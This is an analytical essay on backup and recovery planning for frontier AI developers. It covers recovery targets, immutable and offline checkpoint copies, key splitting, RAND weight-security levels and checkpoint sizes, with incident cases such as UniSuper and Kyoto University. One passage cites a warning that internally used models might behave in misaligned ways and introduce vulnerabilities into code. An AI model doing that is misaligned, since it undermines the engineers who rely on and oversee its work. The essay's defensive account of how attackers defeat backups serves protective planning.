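A delay early in a chain of recovery steps pushes back every later step. If the identity system took nine days to restore, as at Maersk, and the later steps took as long as planned, training would resume on day 18 instead of day 10. The extra eight days would cost $38.4 million.

Customer service can meet its 24-hour target only because it doesn't have to wait for the company's main identity system. CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit advises operators to work out in advance how they could run their most critical systems separately from the rest. One option is what it calls a non-similar facility, a backup site that does the same essential work with different technology. An AI developer could keep its finished models on a second cloud provider's machines, under accounts that its usual administrators do not control. The toolkit warns that such a site adds cost and complexity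 and can have weaknesses of its own. Thieves could also steal the AI developer's model weights from it.

Restarting the service may not be enough to bring customers back, because some business customers might have cut their connections to the developer to protect themselves. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026), written for finance, describes reconnection as a phased process. CPMI-IOSCO suggests that, before reconnecting, the affected organisation show that it understands the cause, has repaired its systems and can offer assurance that they are safe, perhaps with independent confirmation. The developer does not control how long customers take to accept that evidence, so it should track both the date the service is ready and the date customers are using it again.

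### Circular dependencies

A circular dependency exists when staff need system A to restore system B and need B to restore A. These loops are easy to create because it is convenient to keep recovery tools on everyday systems. For example, a company might store its recovery passwords in a vault that checks logins against the identity system. If the identity system fails, nobody can open the vault to get the password needed to restore the identity system. The same problem arises if the key to the backups is stored in a service that requires a working login.

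Automation can add another circular dependency. CPMI-IOSCO recommends infrastructure as code, which means describing servers and networks in files that software can use to rebuild them automatically. This could save a lot of time when rebuilding 12,500 nearly identical servers, but not if the only copies of the files were on the servers that the attacker wiped. The toolkit suggests that a clean backup may need to include identity, network and storage settings as well as data.

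AI developers may also depend on their own models to make repairs. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its filing for a public share offering that its models write "a large and growing share of our code". If an attack took those models offline, engineers would have to repair the systems that run them by writing the code themselves, which would probably be slower.

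The developer could break this loop by keeping a capable model on a few isolated servers, though that creates another copy of the weights to protect. It could instead pay for a competitor's model, using accounts that don't rely on the developer's identity system, but engineers might then send details of a damaged network to a rival. A model with openly downloadable weights would avoid both problems and would probably be good enough for most repair scripts, even if somewhat weaker than the developer's own.

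Engineers would need to review the work of whichever model they use. Anthropic warned in the same filing that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. Tired staff rushing to restart a cluster are more likely to miss these vulnerabilities.

Staff can find these loops before an attack by listing everything each system needs to start, including logins, keys, software and outside suppliers, and then tracing each chain of dependencies back to its beginning. Every chain should start with something that works when all the company's systems are down, such as printed instructions and a key in a safe.

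### Targets in finance

The best-known strict recovery target applies to financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. CPMI-IOSCO's 2016 guidance calls on them to design and test their systems so that they can safely resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. They should also be able to complete settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme but plausible scenarios. The deadline is short because one missed payment can leave the recipient unable to make its own payments.

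Regulators found that a small number of operators had no recovery plans designed for the two-hour target, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*. Some others had plans that fell short in extreme cyberattacks.

The main objection to a fixed deadline is that it encourages operators to reconnect too soon. SIFMA (2023), a trade association for the US securities industry, argued that institutions should aim for a safe and rapid recovery instead of a mandated RTO that could harm them and their customers. SIFMA's members would benefit from looser rules, but regulators share some of its concern. The 2016 guidance tells operators to use judgement before resuming and to plan for missing the target. The 2026 toolkit keeps the two-hour target but warns that an operator that simply resumes in that time may still have the weaknesses that let the attackers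 in.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking into account how critical it is, and relies less on a single deadline. The asset table above follows the same approach.

A two-hour target would make little sense for training. A payment system can meet it by switching to a second site, but a second cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost the example developer another $480 million over the run. A ten-day outage would waste $48 million of compute, so on compute costs alone, the spare cluster would not pay for itself even if an attack were certain.

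Renting a replacement after an attack would be cheaper, and there is a market for short-term compute. Anthropic used about $5 billion worth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. But the training job needs many compatible chips with fast connections between them. Constantin reported that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. The example developer should not assume that it could move its run to whatever machines were available.

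Two hours is more realistic for restoring service to customers, because a standby site can hold a copy of the finished weights, which never change. The target in the table is 24 hours because a chatbot outage, though expensive, is much less likely than a payment system failure to cause other companies to fail. Some customers, such as a hospital that uses the model in urgent care, may need a shorter target.

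Powell's 24-hour target for Active Directory is a good starting point for an AI developer, though it has less authority than the financial rules. It is one executive's aspiration, informed by a painful recovery, rather than a measured result.

### What AI developers have published

No frontier AI developer appears to have published an RTO or RPO for its own systems.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the most likely place to find a recovery target. US companies file this form before they first sell shares to the public, and it must describe the main risks to the business. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover these risks, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz's review of the filing has 35 headings, none about backup or recovery. This is only weak evidence that the filing omits the subject, because Mowshowitz skipped much of the technical and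 routine material, where a company would normally put a warning about outages. OpenAI filed its own registration confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so investors could not compare it with Anthropic's.

Developers' safety policies mostly address dangers other than destructive cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies and identifies nine common elements. Eleven of the companies include measures to prevent unauthorised access to model weights, but recovery from an attack is not among the nine elements. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* likewise describes thresholds for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated AI research. This focus is understandable, since the policies are meant to prevent models from causing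 severe harm, and a wiped cluster mainly hurts its owner.

Developers may well have recovery targets that they don't publish, since publishing them would reveal their expected downtime to attackers. They could still share the figures with regulators or auditors in confidence.

The public commitment closest to a recovery target is Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights for the lifetime of the company. *AI 141 Give Us the Money* describes the promise as a response to concerns about retiring old models. In effect, it sets an RPO of zero for those weights but no RTO. Anthropic can keep the promise only if at least one copy of each model's weights survives any attack.

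## Making backup copies that an attacker cannot delete or steal

The example developer can meet its targets only if a checkpoint no more than a day old survives the attack. Several kinds of protection make that likely, but each can fail in a different way, so a developer needs a combination in which no single mistake or stolen account can destroy every copy.

Every backup an AI developer makes of a model's weights also gives a thief another copy to try to steal, a problem that a shipping line mostly doesn't have.

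### Offline tapes and disks

Staff make an offline copy by writing the checkpoint to tape or disk, reading it back to check the copy, then disconnecting the tape or disk and taking it to another site. Nobody can delete the copy over a network once it is disconnected.

A checkpoint of the example model takes up about ten terabytes if each weight is stored in two bytes and each of the optimizer's numbers in four. A tape drive that writes 400 megabytes a second would take about seven hours to copy it and another seven to read it back, so a daily offline copy is practical, especially with several drives.

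An intruder in the network can wait for staff to load an offline backup tape and then erase it, so staff should never connect all the offline copies at once. A tape in an automated library isn't offline, because anyone who controls the library's software can make the robot load it.

A disk system that staff believe is isolated may have a connection they don't know about. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites one expert who said that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communications a year. It also cites the security company ESET, which identified 17 sets of malicious tools that had used USB devices to enter isolated networks. Staff should therefore use backup media only for backups. A tape in a vault avoids most of these problems, but someone with access to the vault can still burn or steal it.

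### Retention locks

Object storage saves each file as a self-contained unit with its own identifier. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes it as the backbone of storage in AI data centres, partly because it holds huge amounts of data at relatively low cost. Some object storage can also lock a file until a set date, which provides an immutable copy without anyone having to move tapes.

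*Locking objects with Object Lock* explains how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, protects stored files from deletion. The storage must first keep old versions of files, so that uploading a new file under an old name doesn't overwrite anything. Each locked version has a date before which it can't be erased. If an attacker sends an ordinary delete command, AWS reports success but only adds a marker that hides the file, and staff can still retrieve the locked version. A command to erase that specific version produces an error.

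AWS offers two kinds of lock. In governance mode, an administrator with a special permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can remove it or make it expire sooner, not even the root user, who has the most control over the account. Only compliance mode stops an attacker with root access from removing the lock.

AWS's web console automatically asks to bypass governance mode, so an administrator with permission to bypass it can delete a locked file there as if it were unlocked. AWS expects most customers to choose governance mode, because they have no legal or regulatory need for the stricter mode. A company that calls its backups "locked" may therefore mean a lock that its own administrators can lift. AWS's legal holds have no end date, but any user with the right permission can remove them too.

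An attacker can still delete files locked in compliance mode by closing the whole AWS account. The developer should therefore not give its everyday administrators the login that can close the account.

The attacker can also wait for the lock to expire. Suppose the developer locks each checkpoint for 14 days, and an intruder who enters on day 40 quietly stops new backups. The lock on the last good copy expires on day 54, so by day 60 the intruder can erase everything. A 60-day lock would protect that copy until day 100. Keeping 60 daily checkpoints takes about 600 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, this would cost $12,000 a month, about as much as running the training cluster for four minutes.

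AWS also has a variable lock for customers who don't know in advance how long they will need a file. They choose a period, such as 60 days, and place a hold on the file. The 60 days start only when someone releases the hold. An attacker who released it would have to wait 60 days to delete the file, which gives staff time to notice.

### Separate accounts and providers

A retention lock still depends on one cloud account and on the company that runs the cloud. The developer can reduce this dependence by keeping another copy in a second account with its own administrators and logins. Having the second account fetch each checkpoint is safer than having the training cluster send it, because the cluster then needs no permission to write or delete anything in that account.

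This separation fails if one identity system controls both accounts, or if an administrator logs in to both from the same laptop. A second account also offers little protection from the provider's own mistakes, so the developer also needs a copy outside that provider.

#### UniSuper (2024)

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing in early May 2024 because of a mistake at Google. Google staff had left one setting blank when they set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The software defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended.

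The explanations changed over the following weeks. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* reported that a Google spokesperson initially mentioned a previously unknown software bug that had affected UniSuper's secondary systems. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in two geographies, but the deletion had removed both. It added that backups with another provider had minimised data loss and made restoration much easier.

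The other provider's copy survived, and Google's later review reported that backups in its own object storage, in the same region, had also survived and had been "instrumental" in the recovery. The review also described the deleted private cloud as covering two zones of one region, which is less separation than "two geographies" suggests. UniSuper has since added a note to the joint statement referring readers to Google's review.

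UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025), published after an independent audit, calls the fund's backups across several clouds "crucial" and reports that no member data was lost. The copy at another provider clearly helped, but no public account gives the amount of data restored from each set of backups, so outsiders can't tell whether UniSuper would have lost data without it.

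Members could use the website and app again by 13 May, although their balances did not yet include every transaction, according to UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024). The fund needed 14 days to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines and restore everything, even with good backups and Google's engineers working around the clock.

The two duplicates disappeared together because they belonged to the same private cloud. The backups in Google's object storage survived because the error affected only one service in UniSuper's account. An attacker with full control of that account could have tried to delete those backups too, so a copy at another provider would probably matter more in an attack than it did in this accident.

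### Delayed deletion and approval by several people

With delayed deletion, also known as soft delete, a delete command hides a file and starts a waiting period. The system warns the owner, who can cancel the deletion until the period ends. This kind of delay stopped the group Storm-0501 from permanently destroying an encryption key in Azure.

If an administrator can switch off the delay, an attacker can defeat it by doing that first. The warnings may also go to email accounts that the attacker controls or has already wiped. Some deletions don't trigger the safeguard. Google lists soft delete, advance notice and human review among its protections, but UniSuper got no warning because Google sent one only when a customer had asked for the deletion.

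Developers can also protect backups by requiring two or more people to approve a deletion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, calls for approval by at least two people for sensitive operations on models and their keys. It draws on a NIST control that also suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for two of them to conspire.

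Requiring two approvals adds little protection if both pass through the same identity system, because an attacker who controls that system can log in as both people. In its advice on code that handles model weights, RAND said that approval must have no bypass, such as a "force" option or direct access to the files. For its higher security levels, RAND also recommended a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, because an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

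The same delay would suit deleting backups, since a developer rarely needs to do so urgently. Restoring a backup is urgent, because each hour of waiting costs the example developer $200,000. The developer should therefore require several people for both actions, but impose a long delay only on deletion.

### Encryption keys

Encryption lets a developer keep backups in places it doesn't fully trust, because a thief who takes an encrypted tape can't read it without the key. However, if an attacker destroys every copy of the key, the developer can't read the backup either.

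A typical strong encryption key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long and has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A trillion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. If every copy of the key is lost, an encrypted ten-terabyte checkpoint is therefore unreadable, even if it is intact in a distant vault. A retention lock on the checkpoint doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the file.

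The key's small size also makes it easier to steal. RAND notes that many experts consider weights too large to leak through side channels, such as the electrical signals a computer gives off, but a key is small enough. It cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment.

Companies often protect important keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that creates keys and uses them internally without revealing them. The example developer could use one as follows:

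1. The module creates a pair of keys. It gives the public key, which can only encrypt, to the training cluster and keeps the private key, which can decrypt.
2. For each backup, the cluster creates a new random key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
3. The cluster encrypts that random key with the public key, stores the result beside the checkpoint and erases the original.
4. To restore the checkpoint, staff send the encrypted key to the module, which decrypts it.

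If the cluster encrypts its daily backups with a public key and the private key is kept elsewhere, the cluster can't open old backups, and neither can an attacker who takes it over. But the attacker could replace the public key with another, so that nobody at the company could open new backups. Staff would discover this only by regularly trying to decrypt a new backup.

The module also needs protection from its own administrators. Someone with enough rights could order it to decrypt a stolen backup or delete the private key, so both commands should require approval from several people. Attackers could also target the module physically, using methods that RAND lists as including drilling, acid, freezing and unusual clock signals, though RAND expects that only large organisations have the skill to use them.

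Security devices may erase their secrets when tampered with, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest for AI accelerators. This defends well against a thief but helps an attacker who only wants to destroy the private key. The developer therefore shouldn't keep its only copy of the key in one module. It could put a second module at another site and split another copy among several people.

### Splitting a key among five people

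Secret sharing divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can recover the key, but two holders learn nothing about it from their shares. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, works because three points determine a parabola but two do not.

Suppose the secret is the number 42. The developer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and writes:

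*f(x)* = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*²

It calculates *f(x)* for *x* = 1 to 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. Each holder receives one result:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 41 | 93 | 58 |

The developer then erases the formula. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 41 = −55, then adding 97 to get 42. If holders 1 and 2 lose their shares, the other three can calculate 10 × 41 − 15 × 93 + 6 × 58 = −637, then add 97 seven times to get 42. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part.

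A thief who steals shares 1 and 2 learns nothing about the secret. It could be 42 if holder 3 has 41, or 10 if holder 3 has 9, and every number from 0 to 96 remains equally likely. Splitting a real 256-bit key works the same way, with a much larger number in place of 97.

| What happens to the shares | Can the developer recover the key? | Can the thief? |
|---|---|---|
| Holders lose two | Yes, but they can't lose another | No |
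| Holders lose three | No, so the backups are unreadable | No |
| A thief copies two | Yes | No |
| A thief copies three | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the only copies of three | No | Yes |

If a thief steals one or two shares, the developer can issue five new ones based on new random numbers and destroy the old set. Old and new shares don't work together. If a thief gets three, the developer has to change the key and encrypt its backups again. Until the retention locks expire, the developer can't delete the copies that the stolen key opens and can only restrict who can read them.

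Requiring more shares reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of loss. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance each year of losing their share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of a thief getting the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders each have the whole key | 0.00003% | 23% |
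| Three of five shares required | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five shares required | 23% | 0.00003% |

The risks are not independent if all five holders work in one building or keep their shares in the same password manager, so the developer should spread the shares across different places and forms of storage. It must also be able to reach three holders within its four-hour target for recovering keys, even if company phones and email are down.

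The holders also need a safe machine for combining their shares, since it briefly contains the whole key. If holder 3 mistakenly enters 40 instead of 41, the calculation gives the wrong key, 41, with no sign of an error. The holders can detect the mistake by adding a fourth share or by trying to decrypt a backup.

### The conflict with preventing theft

Keeping several copies in different places helps protect against destruction, but preventing theft calls for few copies under close control. RAND's 2024 report makes the best-known case for few copies. It covers only the theft of weights, though it acknowledges that protecting their integrity and availability also matters.

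RAND described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Security level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. At that level, a developer keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and at most 20 people can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and no outside service has access to the weights. RAND reasoned that one poorly protected copy makes careful protection of the others useless.

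These rules allow backups but make them awkward. Taken literally, they would require an executive to approve each daily backup, unless the developer could get approval for the whole schedule. The ban on outside services also seems to conflict with keeping a copy at a second provider. An encrypted copy might be acceptable if the provider never has the key, because the provider then couldn't read the weights.

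The conflict is greater at the higher security levels. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. At that level, RAND allowed several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights, but suggested limiting the data that leaves a site over its network each year to about five per cent of their size. At that rate, the example developer would need 20 years to send its two terabytes of weights to another site.

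SL5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. For this level, RAND recommended an "irrecoverable key policy", under which there is no other way to access the weights if the key is lost. A three-of-five scheme might satisfy this policy if it were the only way to recover the key, but a spare key in a safe would not. RAND also put security well ahead of availability, so staff should not break a security rule even to repair a system that is down.

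These priorities are reasonable if theft would do much more harm than loss, and RAND was concerned about models that could endanger the public in the wrong hands. Some of its experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

#### What later work recommends

Later security work pays more attention to sabotage. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the industry group drafting the SL5 standard, argued that rivals would have a growing incentive to sabotage each other as AI began to automate AI research. Thiergart said nobody knew whether a developer would need days, weeks or months to recover, or whether it could still catch up. Thiergart also estimated that most leading developers were then between SL2 and SL3. If so, most were far from meeting RAND's strictest rules and were closest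 to meeting the rules that allow backups.

The draft standard of March 2026 lists availability as a goal alongside confidentiality and integrity. It places weights in isolated areas called weight enclaves, each within a single building. A developer may have several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly by network, so staff must carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted physical media. A second enclave could serve as an offline backup because an attacker in one would have no direct network route to the other.

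However, the draft doesn't call for such a backup. None of its ten groups of controls is contingency planning, the part of NIST's catalogue that covers backups. Thiergart and colleagues may still consider backups necessary, since their draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and they expect developers to follow most of the existing high-security rules as well.

Government guidance is also at an early stage. Guo and Tomlinson name model theft as a major threat and discuss checkpoints for continuing after hardware failures. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a security framework for AI data centres. A future standard could specify how many copies a developer should keep, but for now each developer has to decide for itself.

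### Three designs compared

The developer could keep many unencrypted copies, one closely guarded copy, or several encrypted copies with a split key. To compare these designs, suppose that each year an attacker has a five per cent chance of copying the file at any ordinary storage site and a five per cent chance of destroying it there, while at the guarded site both chances are one per cent. Assume also that the key shares carry the same risks as before and that all the events are independent. These figures are invented, so only the comparison between the designs is meaningful.

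| Design | Chance of theft | Chance of losing the backup | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plain copies | 14% | 0.01% | A thief needs to enter only one site |
| One guarded copy | 1% | 1% | One attack or mistake can destroy it |
| Three encrypted copies, three-of-five key | 0.02% | 0.13% | Losing three shares makes every copy useless |

Encrypted copies with a split key are less likely to be lost or stolen than the guarded copy. They are more likely to be lost than unencrypted copies, almost entirely because the key could be lost. The guarded copy would be less likely to be lost than the encrypted copies only if each key holder had more than about a 10% chance per year of losing their share.

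This advantage would disappear if a single account could delete all three encrypted copies. If an attacker had a one per cent chance of taking over that account, the chance of loss would rise to about 1.1 per cent, slightly worse than for the guarded copy. Keeping one copy offline or under a compliance lock would prevent this increase.

The calculation covers only backups. The training cluster has to use the weights in readable form, so a thief may be able to take them from there however well the developer protects its backups. Encrypted backups add little to that risk.

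The example developer should therefore encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the cluster and keep three copies: one under a compliance lock in its main cloud, one under a similar lock at another provider, and one offline. It should split the private key among five people and keep working copies of it in two hardware modules. A developer that considers theft far worse than loss could replace the copy at the other provider with one at a second guarded site of its own.

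### How an outsider could judge a design

An auditor, insurer or regulator can learn a lot about a developer's backups without seeing the model. Demonstrations are more useful than written policies, because a policy may describe a lock without making clear who can remove it.

| Question | Sound answer | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Can one account delete every copy? | No | A list of the accounts with delete rights at each site |
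| Can an administrator lift the locks? | No, not even with the most powerful account | A failed attempt to delete a locked test file |
| How long do the locks last? | Longer than an intruder is likely to stay hidden | The lock dates of the oldest and newest copies |
| Is any copy offline? | Yes, on media that staff disconnect and move | Vault records and a visit |
| What if the cloud provider closes the account? | Another copy exists elsewhere | A file restored from the other site |
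| Can one person destroy the key? | No, and no single device holds the only copy | A refused command from one administrator |
| Can one person read a backup? | No, decryption takes several people | A refused request from one key holder |
| Do the key holders still have their shares? | At least four of the five do | A recent test in which they decrypted a backup |
| Do approvals work without the identity system? | Yes | A drill with that system switched off |
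| How many copies of the weights exist? | A known number, each with a named owner | An inventory checked against a search of the network |

The deletion test takes little effort and is hard to fake. The developer creates a small file with a one-day lock, and the auditor watches an administrator try to delete it using the most powerful account. The auditor should also check that the real checkpoints have the same kind of lock.

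The first question matters most, because one such account can undo most of the other protections. The developer will want to keep some of this evidence private, since the location of a vault or the names of key holders would help an attacker. An auditor could inspect the details in confidence and publish only the answers.

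## Backing up checkpoints, training data and code

A protected copy of a checkpoint is quick and cheap to make, even for a model with a trillion parameters. But a training run also needs its data and code to continue, and parts of these, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, could be harder to replace than the weights.

### How large a checkpoint is

Training software usually keeps each weight in two forms. It does most of its arithmetic with a rounded version that takes up two bytes, because accelerators process smaller numbers faster. A single training step changes most weights so slightly that rounding would cancel the change, so the optimizer applies its updates to a more precise master copy, which takes up four bytes. Adam's two running averages take up four bytes each. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add these figures together:

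2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

A checkpoint therefore takes 980 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and 14 terabytes for the example model. An estimate of ten terabytes for the example model is too low for planning because it leaves out the master copy.

Published checkpoint sizes range from 12 to 18 bytes per parameter. The lowest figures leave out the rounded weights, which software can recreate from the master copy. On this basis, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at 840 gigabytes. A real checkpoint in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 2,001 gigabytes for 166.7 billion parameters. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 gigabytes of weights and 148 gigabytes of optimizer data for a 13-billion-parameter model,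 or about 13 bytes per parameter.

The highest figures come from MLPerf Storage, a test of storage systems from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* and Vaske (2025), *Emerging storage requirements for the evolution of AI workloads*, both give 18 terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters. But MLCommons' introduction to the test gives 15 terabytes, and *Running LLM Checkpointing Benchmark using DLIO*, a guide to the underlying software, gives 17.

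Much of this spread probably comes from rounding the test's parameter count to "one trillion". The dimensions in the DLIO guide imply between 1.2 and 1.3 trillion parameters, and StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* puts the largest model in the 2026 round at 1.25 trillion. At 14 bytes per parameter, 1.25 trillion parameters take up 17.5 terabytes.

A difference in units may explain some of the remaining discrepancy. MLCommons lists checkpoint sizes of 105 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, 912 for 70 billion and 5,290 for 405 billion, which are 6 to 7 per cent below what the formula predicts. Programmers often call a gibibyte a gigabyte, although it is about 7 per cent larger. If the MLCommons figures are in gibibytes, all three match the formula to within one per cent.

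The formula therefore holds up well, and the example developer should expect checkpoints of about 14 terabytes. It should still budget for 18, because some developers also save a running average of the weights, which would add four bytes per parameter.

### Copying time and cost

Eighteen terabytes is 144 trillion bits, so a 100-gigabit-per-second network link can copy the checkpoint in 24 minutes.

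| Route | Weights only (2 TB) | Checkpoint (14 TB) | Larger checkpoint (18 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 100 gigabits a second | 3 minutes | 19 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| One tape drive at 400 megabytes a second | 1.4 hours | 9.7 hours | 12.5 hours |

These are best cases, because real links carry other traffic and rarely reach full speed. At half speed, the copy would take 48 minutes, which still fits into a daily schedule. Copying need not slow training, because the software can read a finished checkpoint from shared storage while the accelerators keep running.

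One tape drive would need 25 hours to write an 18-terabyte checkpoint and read it back, so a developer that wants a daily offline copy on tape needs at least two drives.

At the same assumed price as before, $20 per terabyte per month, an 18-terabyte copy under a 60-day lock costs $720.

| Schedule | Copies in 100 days | Most stored at once | Storage cost | Most training an attack could destroy |
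|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 14 | 162 TB | $10,080 | About 7 days |
| Daily | 100 | 1,080 TB | $72,000 | About 1 day |

The weekly schedule costs as much as running the cluster for three minutes, and the daily schedule as much as 22 minutes. Keeping a second set of copies with another provider would double the storage bill, and the first provider might also charge for transferring the data out, which would add $900 per copy at an assumed $50 per terabyte. Daily copies with two providers would then cost $234,000, or about 0.05 per cent of the $480 million run. The developer therefore has little financial reason to copy only once a week.

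### Tiered checkpointing

Daily copies are far too infrequent to deal with ordinary breakdowns. MLCommons used Meta's experience with Llama 3 to estimate how often a large cluster should save its work. In Meta's case, about 16,000 accelerators had 419 failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 48 a day.

MLCommons then applied a rule of thumb that a cluster should save about 20 checkpoints between failures, so that each failure destroys at most five per cent of the work done since the previous failure. For 100,000 accelerators, this means saving a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes. To keep training from waiting on saves more than five per cent of the time, each save could interrupt it for only 4.4 seconds.

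Writing 15 terabytes to shared storage in 4.4 seconds would require an extremely fast system. The fastest system in the 2026 test took about 18 seconds to write the 1.25-trillion-parameter checkpoint, according to StorageReview. Developers therefore use tiered checkpointing, in which software saves checkpoints often to fast, nearby storage and less often to slower storage that is more likely to survive a breakdown.

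TierCheck stores checkpoints in three tiers. Each machine keeps a checkpoint in its own memory, which is enough if the training program crashes but the machine stays on. It sends another to the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack, in case the first machine breaks. A third goes to remote storage, in case the whole rack loses power.

Copying everything to all three tiers at every step would take too long. TierCheck therefore makes a full checkpoint only every hundred or so steps and saves a small, compressed record of the changes in between. After a failure, it loads the newest full checkpoint that every machine can still reach, then applies the recorded changes in order. Han and colleagues tested it on 16 accelerators with models of up to 40 billion parameters, and it recovered from a broken machine 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast as earlier systems. They did not test it on anything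 close to a frontier cluster.

Some developers also save checkpoints to the disks inside their training machines. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, describes a system that saves a 923-gigabyte checkpoint to local disk in about 70 seconds. The checkpoint is lost if the machine has to be replaced.

Evidence from larger runs suggests that this pattern is common. Lockwood's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs that used storage from VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. In a run training a model with about 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and typically took 3.6 minutes to copy. Lockwood could not see the training machines, but inferred that they were saving more often to their own disks. This is plausible, since at Meta only about five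 per cent of failures disabled a whole machine.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 accelerators that saved its work every five minutes to a shared file system. The file system kept two copies of the data across 180 storage machines on the same network as the accelerators. The cluster would therefore lose at most five minutes of training in a hardware failure.

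*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's system, which could save checkpoints to memory, local disk or shared storage. The system put new checkpoints on fast flash drives and later moved them to cheaper magnetic disks. The company kept every checkpoint so that engineers could trace how a model had developed.

### What an attacker could erase

The tiers protect against accidents of increasing size, but an attacker with administrator rights across the cluster and its shared storage could erase them all.

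| Location of the copy | Program crashes | Machine breaks | Rack loses power | Attacker has cluster-wide rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's own memory | Survives | Lost | Lost | Can erase it |
| Neighbour's memory, same rack | Survives | Survives | Lost | Can erase it |
| Machine's own disk | Survives | Often lost | Survives, but out of reach until power returns | Can erase it |
| Shared storage | Survives | Survives | Survives | Can erase it |
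| Locked or offline copy elsewhere | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The attacker would not need much skill to empty the upper tiers. Restarting every machine would clear both memory tiers, and the ordinary command for reinstalling a server would erase its disk. Deleting a file through DeepSeek's file system would have removed both copies. ByteDance's older checkpoints kept their original file paths after they moved to cheaper disks, so one command could have deleted both old and new checkpoints.

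An attacker can strike in the short period before the newest full checkpoint reaches remote storage, and can also delete the older checkpoints already there. Han and colleagues consider it "exceedingly rare" for the newest full checkpoint to vanish from every tier, but their reasoning applies only to accidents. An accident would have to disable the whole cluster during that short period, and an older checkpoint would still remain in remote storage.

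Routine clean-up can give an attacker the rights needed to delete checkpoints. Once every machine has sent its part of a new checkpoint to remote storage, TierCheck has the machines delete older files, including old records of changes that are kept in remote storage. The training job therefore needs permission to delete at least some files there. Unless administrators restrict that permission to the records, an attacker who takes over the job could also delete full checkpoints.

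#### Kyoto University (2021)

Between 14 and 16 December 2021, a clean-up program accidentally deleted about 34 million files, or roughly 77 terabytes, from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage, according to the university's notice in StorageNewsletter's *Kyoto University Lost 77TB of Research Data Due to “Accident” During Backup* (2022). The files belonged to 14 research groups, and the university could not restore four of the groups' data from backup.

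The program was supposed to delete log files more than ten days old. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, released an updated version that replaced the old one while it was still running. HPE said this left some of the program's variables undefined, according to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*. For example, a program meant to clear the "logs" folder inside a storage system may clear the whole system if the folder's name is missing. HPE accepted "100% responsibility", according to The Stack.

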